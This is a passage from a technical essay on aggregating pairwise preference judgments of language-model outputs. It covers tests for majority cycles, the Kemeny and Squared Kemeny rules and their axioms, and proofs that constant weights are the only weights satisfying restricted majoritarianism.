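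Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, found no cycles among four models tested on 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies. They treated each of 45 combinations of instructions, temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) and metric as a rater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three models, so only those three could have formed a cycle. The lack of a cycle doesn't establish their order, because their accuracies lay within two percentage points of one another, too close to tell apart with 253 items. All 45 raters also scored the same items, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 45 independent opinions would be.

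### Telling noise from a real cycle

A cycle among a few raters may not exist in the population they come from. The simplest check is to compare each margin with its standard error, which is roughly √n if n raters compared the pair and opinion is close to evenly split. In the running example, the margins are 2, 2 and 1, and their standard errors are 2, 1.4 and 1.7. None reaches the usual threshold of two standard errors. Even the unanimous 2 to 0 for b over c is weak evidence, since two raters choosing at random would agree half the time.

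Every pairwise majority in a cycle has to pass a statistical test, so the cycle is no more credible than its least certain majority. In a search of thousands of triples, a few cycles will probably pass by chance, and the safest remedy is to test the suspected cycle on fresh labels. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) develops a test of the condition that the population has no majority cycle. A likelihood-ratio test compares how well a model fits the data with and without the condition imposed.

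Extra labels help most on the pair with the narrowest majority in the cycle. If the true split there is 60 to 40, the expected margin reaches two standard errors at about 100 raters. At 55 to 45 it takes about 400, and at 52 to 48 about 2,500. The actual margin will fall short of the expected one about half the time, so a careful plan would double these numbers. Real cycles tend to need many labels to confirm because their narrowest majority can't be very large. If every rater has a complete ranking, the three majority shares in a three-item cycle add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most two thirds.

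If the question is only about these five raters and not a wider population, asking raters 4 and 5 to compare a with c will show whether the cycle in the running example is real. The cycle disappears if both prefer a and stays if either prefers c.

Resampling the raters tests all the arrows together. Each resample draws as many raters as there are in the data, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. One then recounts the majorities, checks for cycles, and repeats the process many times. Each draw takes a rater's whole ballot because the comparisons within it are not independent of one another. With the five raters in the example, one can work out every possible draw, and 36% of them contain a cycle, so the cycle in the example depends heavily on who took part. With so few raters, though, resampling can miss preferences that others may hold. None of the five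 put c above b, so no resample includes that preference, although the next rater might well have it.

*Game Arena* (2026), a study in which eight language models played the social deduction game Werewolf, shows how cycles caused by noise disappear as data accumulate. Samples of 1,000 games contained two cycles on average, resamples the size of the full dataset (31,472 games) averaged 0.047, and the full dataset had none. A real cycle would have become clearer with more games.

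Asking one language model the same questions repeatedly tests whether its answers are stable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could return the same circular answers on every run, which would make its results stable but still inconsistent. More runs reduce the randomness in that judge's results, but they don't show what other judges would prefer.

A tiny change can also reverse the arrow between two nearly tied items. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts a win only when the judge's preference exceeds 0.525. The cyclic patterns in that study also appear without this threshold, so the threshold does not cause them.

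Some studies find "cyclic" structure that is not a majority cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tests the Bradley–Terry model on 15,001 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of language models. Bradley–Terry gives each alternative one score and derives every win probability from the difference between two scores. Xing fitted it to the votes, generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the fit, and measured the cyclic part of each to see how much misfit chance alone would cause. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the artificial data and was 4.2% in the real votes, a gap that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

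The result is good evidence against a single score per model, but majorities with no cycle can also fail this test. In an example from Xing, a beats both b and c with about 60% of the votes, and b beats c with about 88%. The majorities give the order a, b, c, with no cycle. Yet the Bradley–Terry model cannot match these percentages, and if raters compare each pair equally often, its best fit ranks b above a.

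### Mixtures of consistent orderings

Even a cycle that passes all these checks need not mean that anyone's preferences are circular. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for code, a third for mathematics and a third for fiction, and everyone ranks three models a > b > c on code, b > c > a on mathematics and c > a > b on fiction. The pooled votes contain a cycle with 2 to 1 majorities, and collecting more votes on the same mix of prompts will not remove it, although there is no cycle within any type of prompt. Xing similarly warns that pooling Chatbot Arena votes across prompts and annotators can itself create cyclic patterns.

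Something similar may happen inside a single language model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They asked each model about each pair repeatedly, using four wordings and presenting the options in both orders. In one dilemma, about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

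The first test was whether one ordering plus random noise could explain the answers. If so, whenever most answers favor a over b and b over c, the share favoring a over c should be at least the larger of the other two shares. The answers broke this rule more than chance would explain for nearly every combination of model and task, and they remained significantly inconsistent when the wording and order were held fixed. The rule is stricter than requiring no majority cycles. For example, shares of 70% for a over b, 70% for b over c and 60% for a over c break it, although the majorities agree on the order a, b, c.

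Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model, in which each answer comes from one of several orderings, chosen at random, with some noise added. It often predicted new answers better than a single ordering did. The effective number of orderings was 2.6 for human answers to the moral dilemmas and ranged from 1 to nearly 5 for the language models, depending on the model and task.

But better predictions don't show that the orderings are real. The mixture needed almost five orderings to describe OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, where only one order is correct. Those orderings can hardly be competing values and may just be a flexible way to describe errors. The data don't record which answers came from the same ordering, so the researchers have to infer it from the pooled frequencies.

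The check is more direct with separate raters, because each rater's ballot shows whether that rater is consistent, and the type of prompt is usually recorded. One can recount the majorities for each type of prompt or group of raters, using groups fixed in advance, because small groups chosen after the fact can produce or remove a cycle by chance. If a cycle appears in the pooled votes but in none of the groups, separate rankings may be more useful than one combined ranking.

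## Reasons for and against resolving cycles by the Kemeny rule

When a cycle remains after these checks, the analyst has to choose which majorities to overrule. The Kemeny rule overrules those with the smallest total margin. Protecting the largest majorities first, or counting how many rivals each alternative beats, also sounds sensible. The main argument for the Kemeny rule is that it is the only rule with certain combinations of attractive properties.

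### The theorems for complete rankings

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that on complete rankings only the Kemeny rule meets three conditions:

- Renaming the alternatives renames them in the result and changes nothing else (neutrality).
- If two separate groups of raters have some best rankings in common, the best rankings of the merged group are exactly those (reinforcement).
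- If a stands directly above b in a best ranking, no majority prefers b to a. If the raters split evenly on a and b, swapping these neighbors gives another best ranking.

Lederer (2024) points out in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that other writers often weaken the last condition to require only that a Condorcet winner come first. The theorem is false in that form. One counterexample is the rule that takes the best Kemeny rankings and, if several tie, keeps those whose top alternative is the first choice of the most raters. This rule is neutral, satisfies reinforcement and always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it differs from the Kemeny rule. If one rater ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, the Kemeny rule keeps all six possible rankings, while this rule discards the two that start with b.

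Young later replaced the Condorcet condition with conditions about removing alternatives. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, restate that result with six axioms, which only the Kemeny rule satisfies together. Dropping any one of them lets in other rules:

| Axiom | Requirement | Another rule that meets the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which rater submitted which ranking | Kemeny, but some raters count twice |
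| Neutrality | It makes no difference what the alternatives are called | Kemeny, but one particular pair counts twice |
| Unanimity | If all raters submit the same ranking, that ranking is the only result | Declare all rankings tied |
| Reinforcement | Merged groups keep exactly the best rankings they share | Respect as many majorities as possible, whatever their margins |
| Independence at the top | Removing the first-placed alternative leaves the order of the rest unchanged | Put the alternative with the lowest Borda score last, remove it, recount and repeat |
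| Independence at the bottom | Removing the last-placed alternative leaves the order of the rest unchanged | Put the alternative with the highest Borda score first, remove it, recount and repeat |

Anonymity, neutrality and unanimity are hard to object to, so the case for the Kemeny rule depends more on reinforcement. Suppose six raters split evenly among the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. These three rankings tie, and by reinforcement a seventh rater who submits a, b, c should break the tie in favor of that ranking. The Kemeny rule does this, but a rule that ignores margins still returns a three-way tie because the majorities still form a cycle.

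The independence axioms apply only when alternatives are removed from the top or bottom of the ranking. Among the five raters from the first section, the constant-weight result is a, b, c, d. Removing d leaves a, b, c, and removing a leaves b, c, d. But removing b puts c ahead of a, because the 2 to 1 majority for c over a no longer conflicts with the other majorities. Independence for every removal would be too much to ask, since by Arrow's impossibility theorem, a rule for three or more alternatives that respects unanimous preferences can have it only if one rater dictates the result.

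### Shared winners and near-copies

The Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings but not for winners. Suppose a group of ten raters votes as follows: four rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a, and three rank c, a, b. The Kemeny ranking is a, b, c. In a second group of five, three rank a, c, b and two rank c, a, b, so the Kemeny ranking is a, c, b. Both groups put a first, but among all fifteen raters c beats a by 8 to 7 and b by 8 to 7, so c comes first.

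Young and Levenglick also prove that, with three or more alternatives, any method that always elects the Condorcet winner, including the Kemeny rule, can reject a winner that two groups share when their ballots are combined. Borda scores add up across groups, so a shared winner stays the winner, but a Condorcet winner can lose. Anyone who uses the Kemeny rule on comparisons collected in batches should rerun it on all the ballots, because the overall winner can differ even if every batch had the same one.

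Adding near-copies of an alternative can also change the result, which Boehmer and colleagues list among the Kemeny rule's failures. Suppose the language model had written response a three times with trivial changes, and each rater treated the copies alike. Ranking all three copies above c would now overrule a total margin of 3, one for each copy, while ranking c above b would still overrule a margin of only 2. So c would move from third place to first, although no rater had changed their mind. This seems a more serious worry for language-model outputs than for elections, since models often produce near-duplicates. The simplest precaution is to remove them before the comparison starts.

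### What survives with incomplete ballots

Under a weight rule, the score of a ranking is a sum with one term for each rater, and that term depends only on the rater's own ballot. For two groups N and M with no rater in common, this means

score of R in the merged group = score of R in N + score of R in M

If some ranking is best in both groups, it maximizes each term of the sum, and any ranking that falls short in either group has a lower sum. The best rankings of the merged group are therefore exactly those that are best in both groups, whatever the ballot sizes and the rule's weight function.

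When ballots are small, the sets of rankings they leave tied often overlap. With three alternatives, a rater who reports only a > b leaves three rankings tied, a > b > c, a > c > b, and c > a > b. A rater who reports only b > c leaves a > b > c, b > a > c, and b > c > a. Only a > b > c is in both sets, so it is the only ranking left when the two ballots are combined.

Some reasonable-looking methods lack this property. For example, an analyst might replace the counts with percentages and choose the ranking that overrules the smallest total of percentage margins. Percentages don't add up across groups as counts do, so two groups can share a single best ranking and lose it when they merge. This can happen when one group supplies most of the comparisons for one pair and the other group supplies most of those for another.

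Anonymity and neutrality also hold for every weight rule, since the weights depend only on ballot size. Independence at the top and bottom holds under constant weights, because removing the first or last alternative only removes the pairs that contain it. It can fail under a weight of 1/size, because removing an alternative also changes the weight of the remaining pairs. Suppose one rater ranks x, a, b and another reports only b over a. The first rater's comparisons count for 1/3 each and the second's for 1, so the result is x, b, a. Without x, both ballots have size 1, so a and b tie. An analyst could avoid this by keeping the old weights, but then the order of a and b would depend on an alternative that has been removed.

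The theorems for complete rankings give no basis for choosing a weight function, because every weighted Kemeny rule is the same as the ordinary Kemeny rule when all rankings are complete. Choosing one requires axioms about incomplete rankings.

A rule for resolving cycles should also respect every strict majority when there is no cycle, and the constant-weight rule does. As in the running example, each overruled majority lowers a ranking's score by the majority's margin. If the majorities contain no cycle, one can build a ranking by repeatedly taking an alternative that none of the remaining ones beats. Such an alternative always exists, since otherwise tracing defeats backward would eventually lead around a cycle. The finished ranking overrules no majority, so it has the highest possible score, and any ranking that overrules a strict majority scores at least 1 less. The best rankings are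 therefore exactly those that respect every strict majority. Pairs that are tied, or that nobody compared, can go in any order the other pairs allow.

With other weights, the same argument applies to weighted majorities, which need not be majorities of raters. For example, under a weight of 1/size, two raters who report only b over a have a total weight of 2, so they outweigh three raters who put a over b in complete rankings of four alternatives, whose total weight is 1/2.

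Under the Kemeny rule, a cycle among poor responses can't push one of them above a response that beats them all. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) includes a well-known result for complete rankings. If the alternatives fall into two sets, and each member of the first beats each member of the second by a strict majority, every Kemeny ranking places the whole first set on top. The same argument holds for incomplete ballots. In any other ranking, some member of the second set is directly above a member of the first, and swapping the two raises the score without affecting any other pair.

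### Other rules for the same cycle

Four other rules are common. Borda ranks alternatives by Borda score. Copeland ranks them by the number of rivals they beat minus the number that beat them. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would close a cycle with those already accepted. The Schulze method puts a above b if the strongest chain of majorities from a to b is stronger than the strongest chain from b to a, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin.

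| Rule | What it does with a cycle | Result for the five raters | Effect of uneven numbers of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, constant weights | Overrules the smallest total margin | a, b, c, d | Pairs with more comparisons can have larger margins, which cost more to overrule |
| Borda | Ignores it and adds up scores | Depends on how one handles gaps | Counting wins favors alternatives that appear in many comparisons |
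| Copeland | Ties the members of a three-way cycle, unless other rivals separate them | b and c tie for first | A majority of one rater counts as much as a majority of 100 |
| Ranked pairs | Overrules majorities that conflict with larger ones | a, b, c, d | Pairs with more comparisons tend to come first in line |
| Schulze | Compares the weakest links of chains | a, b, c, d | One pair with few comparisons can weaken a whole chain |

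Incomplete rankings affect Borda most, because its usual definition needs complete ones. If each reported win earns a point, a and b tie at 5. Subtracting a point for each loss puts b first, with a and c tied behind it. Dividing wins by comparisons gives the order b, c, a, d. With complete rankings, all three versions would give the same order.

Borda can also disagree sharply with the Kemeny rule on complete rankings. In an example from Lederer, three voters rank a > b > c > d, two rank b > c > d > a, and two rank c > d > a > b. The Borda scores are 11 for a, 12 for b, 13 for c and 6 for d. The Kemeny ranking is a > b > c > d, so the two rules put the top three in opposite orders.

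Such clashes seem to be unusual. In Boehmer and colleagues' simulated elections with 100 voters and 10 candidates, the Borda rankings were generally close to the Kemeny ranking. Rankings by the number of first places were much further from it. When voters and candidates had random positions on a line and voters preferred nearby candidates, the first-place rankings disagreed with the Kemeny ranking on 43% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected from a random order.

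With three alternatives in a cycle and three different margins, Kemeny and ranked pairs always agree. Overruling one majority is enough to break the cycle, and the Kemeny rule overrules the weakest because it minimizes the total margin of the overruled majorities. Ranked pairs accepts the two larger majorities and then has to reject the weakest. The Schulze method and Condorcet's own proposal for three candidates give the same order.

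With four alternatives, the Kemeny rule can disagree with ranked pairs and Schulze. Suppose w beats x by 5, x beats y and z by 4 each, and y and z each beat w by 3, while nobody has compared y with z. There are two cycles, and both contain w over x. The Kemeny rule overrules that majority, which has a margin of 5, because keeping it would mean overruling both y over w and z over w, whose margins total 6. It therefore ranks w last. Ranked pairs starts by accepting w over x, which has the largest margin, and ranks w first, as does Schulze.

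Neither answer is clearly wrong. The Kemeny rule treats two moderate majorities as better evidence than one larger one, while ranked pairs never overrides a majority to preserve several smaller ones. With incomplete ballots, the margin of 5 might only mean that more raters saw both w and x, which would make giving it priority harder to defend. However, ranked pairs and Schulze handle near-copies better. With three copies of a in the running example, both still rank a copy of a first.

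Boehmer and colleagues note that even checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking is computationally hard, so outsiders can't easily audit the result. They consider this a drawback for democratic uses, but it probably matters less to a team that ranks a few model outputs for its own purposes.

### When a bare majority decides everything

If 51 of 100 raters submit the same complete ranking and the other 49 also rank every item, the Kemeny rule returns the ranking shared by the 51. A majority supports its order for every pair of items, so the other 49 have no influence, however much they agree with one another.

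Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that in many applications it is unacceptable for the Kemeny rule to follow the majority-weight criterion and ignore the rest. Someone who sorts hotels with weights of 60% on price, 30% on reviews and 10% on location would get the list sorted by price alone. A criterion can dominate even without a majority of the weight. In another example, 25 cities are ranked by GDP per capita (weight 40%), air quality (30%) and sunniness (30%). The first seven cities in the Kemeny ranking are the first seven by GDP per capita, in the same order.

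Their alternative is to square each swap distance before adding up:

choose the ranking R that minimizes Σᵢ (distance from rater i's ranking to R)²

In 1959 Kemeny also proposed the "mean" ranking, which minimizes the sum of squared distances to the raters' rankings. The rule that now bears his name gives the "median" ranking, which minimizes the sum of unsquared distances. Young and Levenglick preferred the median because the mean doesn't always follow majorities. Squaring makes one large disagreement count more than several small ones with the same total distance, so the mean moves toward raters whom the median would overrule on nearly everything.

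For example, let two raters rank a, b, c, d and a third rank d, c, b, a. These rankings disagree on all six pairs, so each swap away from the first is a swap toward the second:

| Swaps away from a, b, c, d | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 | 7 | 27 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |

The Kemeny rule makes no swaps, so its ranking agrees with the two raters on all six pairs. The Squared Kemeny rule makes two swaps, so its ranking agrees with them on four pairs and with the third rater on two.

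Lederer and colleagues turn this pattern into an axiom, 2-Rankings-Proportionality. It applies when the raters submit only two different rankings, with shares α and 1 − α, that disagree on d pairs. The result must agree with the first ranking on αd of those pairs and with the second on the other (1 − α)d, rounded to whole numbers. The squared rule satisfies the axiom because a result x swaps from the first ranking toward the second has a weighted sum of squared distances αx² + (1 − α)(d − x)², which is smallest at x = (1 − α)d. Without the squares, the sum changes at a constant rate as x grows, so it is smallest at x = 0 or x = d unless the shares are equal.

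The Squared Kemeny rule is provably the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, 2-Rankings-Proportionality and a mild continuity condition, which requires that a large enough group can overrule any fixed opposition. This result closely mirrors Young and Levenglick's theorem for the Kemeny rule. Both rules add up penalties over raters and satisfy reinforcement, so the choice between them is about whether to follow majorities or to share influence.

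With more than two different rankings, the guarantee becomes weaker. If a ranking has share α, its distance from the result is at most

√((1 − α)/α) × m(m − 1)/2

where m is the number of alternatives. The proof is short. Write D for the largest possible distance, m(m − 1)/2. Choosing the ranking itself would cost at most (1 − α)D², since its own supporters would add nothing. A result at distance d from it costs at least αd². The chosen result can't cost more than the ranking itself, so αd² ≤ (1 − α)D², which gives the bound.

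At a share of 80%, the bound allows disagreement on up to half of all pairs, though strict proportionality would allow only 20%. At 50% or less, it allows disagreement on every pair. The actual worst cases are better than the bound suggests. Lederer and colleagues computed them for six alternatives and found that agreement with a ranking was roughly proportional to its share, except for small groups. For example, the rule can return the exact reverse of a ranking with a share of about 17%. Under the Kemeny rule, this can happen to any ranking with a share below one half.

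Sharing influence has drawbacks. In the example with three raters, five rankings are two swaps from a, b, c, d, and all five tie under the squared rule. The rule fixes how many pairs the minority wins but not which ones. Two of the tied rankings start with a, two with b and one with c, so a might not come first even though the majorities contain no cycle and a beats every other alternative by 2 to 1. The squared rule is also easier to manipulate in one respect. A rater can sometimes use a false ballot to move the result to a ranking that lies between the old result and the rater's true ranking, which is impossible under the Kemeny rule.

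Incomplete ballots are a further problem because these theorems assume complete rankings. The two peer graders from the first section compared 190 and 3 pairs, so their largest possible squared distances are 36,100 and 9. The grader with the larger ballot could have about 4,000 times as much influence as the other, far more than under constant weights. Dividing each distance by the number of pairs on the ballot before squaring would remove this imbalance, but the proportionality theorems don't cover that version.

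Proportional influence makes sense when the inputs are criteria with deliberately chosen weights, or when people with different tastes will all use several items from the list. Lederer and colleagues give the examples of friends ranking music and a hiring committee that doesn't know which candidates will accept an offer. Proportional influence also suits repeated decisions, where a minority could otherwise lose every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) considers the squared objective for choosing a single scoring formula that will rank many batches of items.

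Proportionality makes much less sense when there is a correct order and the raters are trying to find it. If 30% of the judges of factual answers favor longer ones, their preference shouldn't decide 30% of the disputed pairs. Following the majority is better, provided that most judges are right more often than wrong and don't share the same mistakes. Under a standard model of random errors, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order. Proportionality also doesn't help much when only one response will be used, since a single first place can't be divided among the raters.

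## Giving every comparison the same weight

The axiom that a rule must follow the majority on every pair doesn't help in choosing a weight function, because it excludes all of them. Some ballots produce a majority cycle, and any rule that outputs a ranking must then overrule at least one majority in the cycle.

One repair is to require the rule to follow the majorities only when they are consistent. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) defines such a requirement for models that score responses, and notes that it has no effect once there is a cycle. The version in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* applies only when the majorities form a ranking. The drawback is that a single cycle removes the requirement for every pair. If three poor responses form a cycle, the rule can ignore a majority between two other responses, even if nobody compared those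 two with the three.

Incomplete ballots also raise the question of what counts as a majority. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) require that more than half of all voters report a comparison, counting voters who never saw the pair in the total. In the running example, three of the five raters put a over b, but no other comparison has more than two supporters. By this standard b over c is not a majority, even though every rater who compared the two put b first. An axiom that uses this definition would rarely apply where each rater compares only a few alternatives.

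### Pairs outside every cycle

Terzopoulou and Endriss restrict the axiom one pair at a time. They call two alternatives a and b independent if no ballot compares either of them with a third alternative. Raters may still compare a with b, and they may compare the other alternatives with each other.

For example, suppose one rater reports a over b, c over d and c over e, and another reports d over e. Then a and b are independent of c, d and e. If the first rater had reported c over b instead of c over e, that single comparison would have been enough to end the independence.

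An independent pair cannot lie on a majority cycle. If a beats b, a cycle through both would need b to beat some third alternative, but nobody compared b with anything except a. Swapping a and b in any ranking also affects only its agreement with the reported comparisons between a and b, even if other alternatives are ranked between them.

A weight rule therefore treats an independent pair as a separate weighted vote. Exchanging a and b changes the score by the difference between the total weight of the raters who prefer a and that of the raters who prefer b. Every best ranking places the alternative with the greater total above the other. The other comparisons on the ballots affect this order only by adding to the ballot sizes.

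### Restricted majoritarianism and the theorem

The axiom of restricted majoritarianism applies only to independent pairs. If a and b are independent and more raters report a over b than b over a, every ranking in the result must put a above b, even when several rankings tie for best.

Terzopoulou and Endriss state in Theorem 5 that, among the weight rules that output a ranking, only the constant-weight rule satisfies this axiom. It does so because equal weights give the side with more raters the greater total weight.

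To show that no other weight rule does, take any two ballot sizes s and t and any odd number n of raters greater than 1. Let the raters submit these ballots:

- (n − 1)/2 raters report a over b, together with s − 1 unrelated pairs.
- (n + 1)/2 raters report b over a, together with t − 1 unrelated pairs.

None of the unrelated pairs contains a or b, so a and b are independent, and b has a majority of exactly one rater. The axiom requires every best ranking to put b above a, so the second group must have the greater total weight on this pair:

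(n − 1)/2 × w(s) < (n + 1)/2 × w(t)

Rearranging gives

w(s)/w(t) < (n + 1)/(n − 1) = 1 + 2/(n − 1)

| Number of raters n | The ratio w(s)/w(t) must be below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 1.02 |
| 1,001 | 1.002 |

A weight function depends on ballot size and not on the number of raters n, so the ratio w(s)/w(t) must satisfy the axiom for every n. A ratio of 1.01 satisfies it with 199 raters but violates it with 201, when the two sides' weighted totals tie at 101. Any other ratio above 1 also fails once n is large enough, so w(s) cannot be greater than w(t). Exchanging s and t shows that w(t) cannot be greater than w(s) either, so w(s) = w(t). Since s and t could be any sizes, w is constant.

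### A minority that wins under 1/size

The equal-and-even-weight rule, with w = 1/size, can violate the axiom with only three raters. In one example, the first rater reports only a over b, and the other two each report b over a, c over d and e over f. The first rater's comparison has weight 1 and each of the others' comparisons has weight 1/3, so a beats b by 1 to 2/3 although two of the three raters prefer b.

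The result for a and b depends on how much the two raters say about other things:

| Unrelated pairs on each of the two longer ballots | Weight for a over b | Weight for b over a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | b above a |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | a above b |
| 5 | 1 | 1/3 | a above b |

The tie violates the axiom, which requires b to be above a in every best ranking. Terzopoulou gives a similar example about reviewing papers. One reviewer wants to accept the first paper, while two want to reject it and accept the second. Under 1/size, the vote on the first paper is a tie.

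In the three-rater example, two raters lose the vote on a and b because they also answered questions about c, d, e and f. Nobody disputes those answers, and they have no bearing on a and b. Raters who cared mainly about a and b would do better to leave the rest blank. Under constant weights, a rater's comparison of a and b counts the same regardless of the rater's other answers.

Terzopoulou and Endriss call the axiom "weak (and hence indisputable)", which seems slightly too strong. Someone might accept the minority's win because they believe that raters with short ballots think harder about each comparison, or because they believe that every rater should have the same total influence and the two raters used two thirds of theirs on other comparisons. But the usual objection to majority rule does not apply here, since cycles cannot arise on these pairs.

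### Winners and shortlists

When only a winner is needed, Terzopoulou and Endriss represent the result as a set of pairs that ranks the winner above every other alternative. A weight rule then scores each alternative by the total weight of the comparisons that rank it above another, and the alternative with the highest score wins.

Restricted majoritarianism is too strong for a result that doesn't rank every pair. If c is the single winner, the result contains neither a over b nor b over a, so it can't reflect a majority between them. The weakened axiom only requires that the result not contain b over a when a and b are independent and more raters report a over b than b over a. With a single winner, b may not win. With a set of k winners, the result puts every member of the set over every alternative outside it, so b may be in the set only if a is too. When the result is a complete ranking,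 the two axioms are equivalent, because a ranking that does not put b above a must put a above b.

As with rankings, the constant-weight rule is the only weight rule for a single winner that satisfies the weakened axiom (Theorem 11). The same is true for sets of k winners, with k fixed and greater than 1 (Theorem 16).

The proof for a single winner uses the same ballots as before, but with separate alternatives in each unrelated pair. The smaller group gives a score of (n − 1)/2 × w(s) to a and to the upper alternative in each of its unrelated pairs. The larger group gives a score of (n + 1)/2 × w(t) to b and to the upper alternative in each of its own unrelated pairs. If the smaller group's score is at least as high as the larger group's, a wins or ties for the win even though a majority prefers b. The axiom therefore implies the same inequality as before, and letting n grow again shows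 that the weights are equal.

It matters that the unrelated pairs don't overlap. If all the raters in one group had put c above both d and e, c would have twice the score of that group's choice between a and b, so c could win outright, and the axiom would then require nothing.

The three-rater example also applies here. Under 1/size weights, a scores 1 and b, c and e score 2/3 each, so a wins against the majority. Under constant weights, b, c and e tie for first with 2 points each, and a scores 1.

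### Why independence has to be strict

Terzopoulou considers a looser definition that counts a and b as independent if exchanging them leaves every ballot free of cycles. The constant-weight rule for winners would then fail. Suppose one rater reports b over a, a over c and b over c, and two others report only a over c. The only rater who compared a and b prefers b, but a has three wins and b has two, so a wins.

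The theorem for rankings appears to fail under this change, although Terzopoulou writes that it would survive. Suppose three raters report one pair each: a over b, b over c, and c over a. Exchanging a and b creates no cycle on any ballot, so they are independent under the looser definition. The constant-weight rule leaves three rankings tied, including b, c, a, which contradicts the 1 to 0 majority for a over b. The looser definition only concerns cycles within individual ballots, but several ballots can form a cycle together even when none contains one.

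### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares weight rules only with one another, and many rules outside the Kemeny family also satisfy the axiom. Ranked pairs and Schulze do, because no other majorities can affect an independent pair. Copeland and the versions of Borda that count reported wins do too, because neither alternative takes part in any other contest, so the majority's choice has the better record. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* (2022) describes a method that discards the majorities with the smallest margin in each cycle and keeps the rest. This method always keeps a majority on an independent pair, because that majority is not in any cycle. The theorem therefore supports equal weights within the Kemeny family but gives no reason to choose that family.

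The Squared Kemeny rule is an exception when applied to the reported pairs. Suppose three raters compare four separate pairs, and raters 2 and 3 disagree with rater 1 on all of them. Following the majority on all four pairs gives a total squared distance of 16. Following rater 1 on one pair reduces the total to 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, and following rater 1 on two gives 12. The rule therefore follows rater 1 on exactly one pair. The pairs are independent, so even this limited form of majority rule conflicts with giving groups of raters influence in proportion to their size.

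A weight rule also can't depend on who the rater is. Two ballots of the same size get the same weight even if one comes from an expert and the other from someone who guesses. The axiom likewise counts the raters on each side regardless of how reliable they are. If one rater is known to be right much more often than two others, following the two on an isolated pair could be a mistake. The theorem does not show that weighting by accuracy is wrong, because its setup leaves accuracy out.

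The proof assumes that the number of raters is unlimited. If there are at most N raters, the weights only have to be close to one another. Terzopoulou proves, for yes-or-no judgments, that the ratio of any two weights must be less than k/(k − 1), where k is N/2 rounded up. The same calculation works for independent pairs. With at most five raters, one comparison must weigh less than 1.5 times as much as another, and with at most 100, less than 50/49 (about 1.02) times as much.

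Endriss lists a weight function that makes use of this room, which he calls "almost constant":

w(size) = 1 + 1/Ω^size

where Ω is a large number. If Ω is a million, it would take about two million raters for this function to break the axiom. With fewer, it practically amounts to the constant-weight rule with ties broken in favor of smaller ballots.

A different axiom gives exactly equal weights with only two raters. Terzopoulou calls it backward majoritarianism: if every best ranking puts a above b, and the two are independent, a majority of the raters who compared them must prefer a. Suppose one rater reports a over b on a ballot of size s, another reports b over a on a ballot of size t, and no other comparisons involve a or b. If the weights differ, the heavier comparison decides the order even though the vote is 1 to 1, which violates the axiom, so the weights must be equal. This proof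 is simpler, but the axiom is easier to dispute because it rules out using ballot size even to break a tie.

The number of alternatives must be unlimited too. With m alternatives, a ballot that contains an independent pair can contain at most (m − 2)(m − 3)/2 other pairs. For 20 student submissions, such a ballot has at most 154 pairs in total, while a complete ranking has 190. A complete ranking of the 20 submissions cannot contain an independent pair, so the axiom limits its weight only if the same weight function must also work for tasks with at least 22 submissions. An instructor who chose a new weight function for every task could satisfy the axiom and still give complete rankings any weight.

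### Other reasons for equal weights

Terzopoulou mentions another principle that leads to the constant-weight rule. Under this principle, the result stays the same if several raters with compatible ballots and no comparisons in common send one messenger to report all their comparisons on a single ballot. A comparison's weight therefore can't depend on the size of its ballot.

Constant weights are useful when nobody can verify how many people are behind a set of accounts. Under 1/size weights, a rater who ranked four responses could split the six comparisons among six accounts and raise the comparisons' total weight from 1 to 6. With constant weights, the total is 6 whether or not the rater splits them. The constant-weight result depends only on the pairwise counts, so an analyst can also compute it from data that don't record which rater made which comparison.

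Equal weighting is the default in training reward models, which learn to score responses from people's comparisons. In the standard setup that Hollender and Kraiczy describe, the training loss has one term for each reported comparison, so a rater who reports ten comparisons contributes ten terms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that even with equal weights, the best fit can reverse a preference that all raters share if the scores must be a polynomial of limited degree in the responses' features. A weight rule avoids this on complete rankings, where it is the Kemeny rule and so never reverses a unanimous preference, but every weight rule can fail in this way on incomplete ballots. Suppose one rater reports a over b, and b over each of c, d and e, while another reports a over b, and each of c, d and e over a. The two ballots have the same size, and both raters prefer a to b. Yet every best ranking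 puts b first and a last, which agrees with six of the eight comparisons, while a ranking with a above b agrees with at most five.

The constant-weight rule also follows many more majorities than the axiom requires. *Decomposition-Based Constructive Heuristics for the Linear Ordering Problem* (Ando, Sugimoto and Sukegawa, 2026) restates a theorem about groups of alternatives linked by majority cycles. If the groups are ordered so that every majority between groups favours the alternative in the earlier group, then joining a best ranking of each group in that order gives a best ranking of all the alternatives. Every best ranking must follow all the majorities between groups, because overruling one adds its margin to the ranking's loss and cannot reduce the loss inside the groups.

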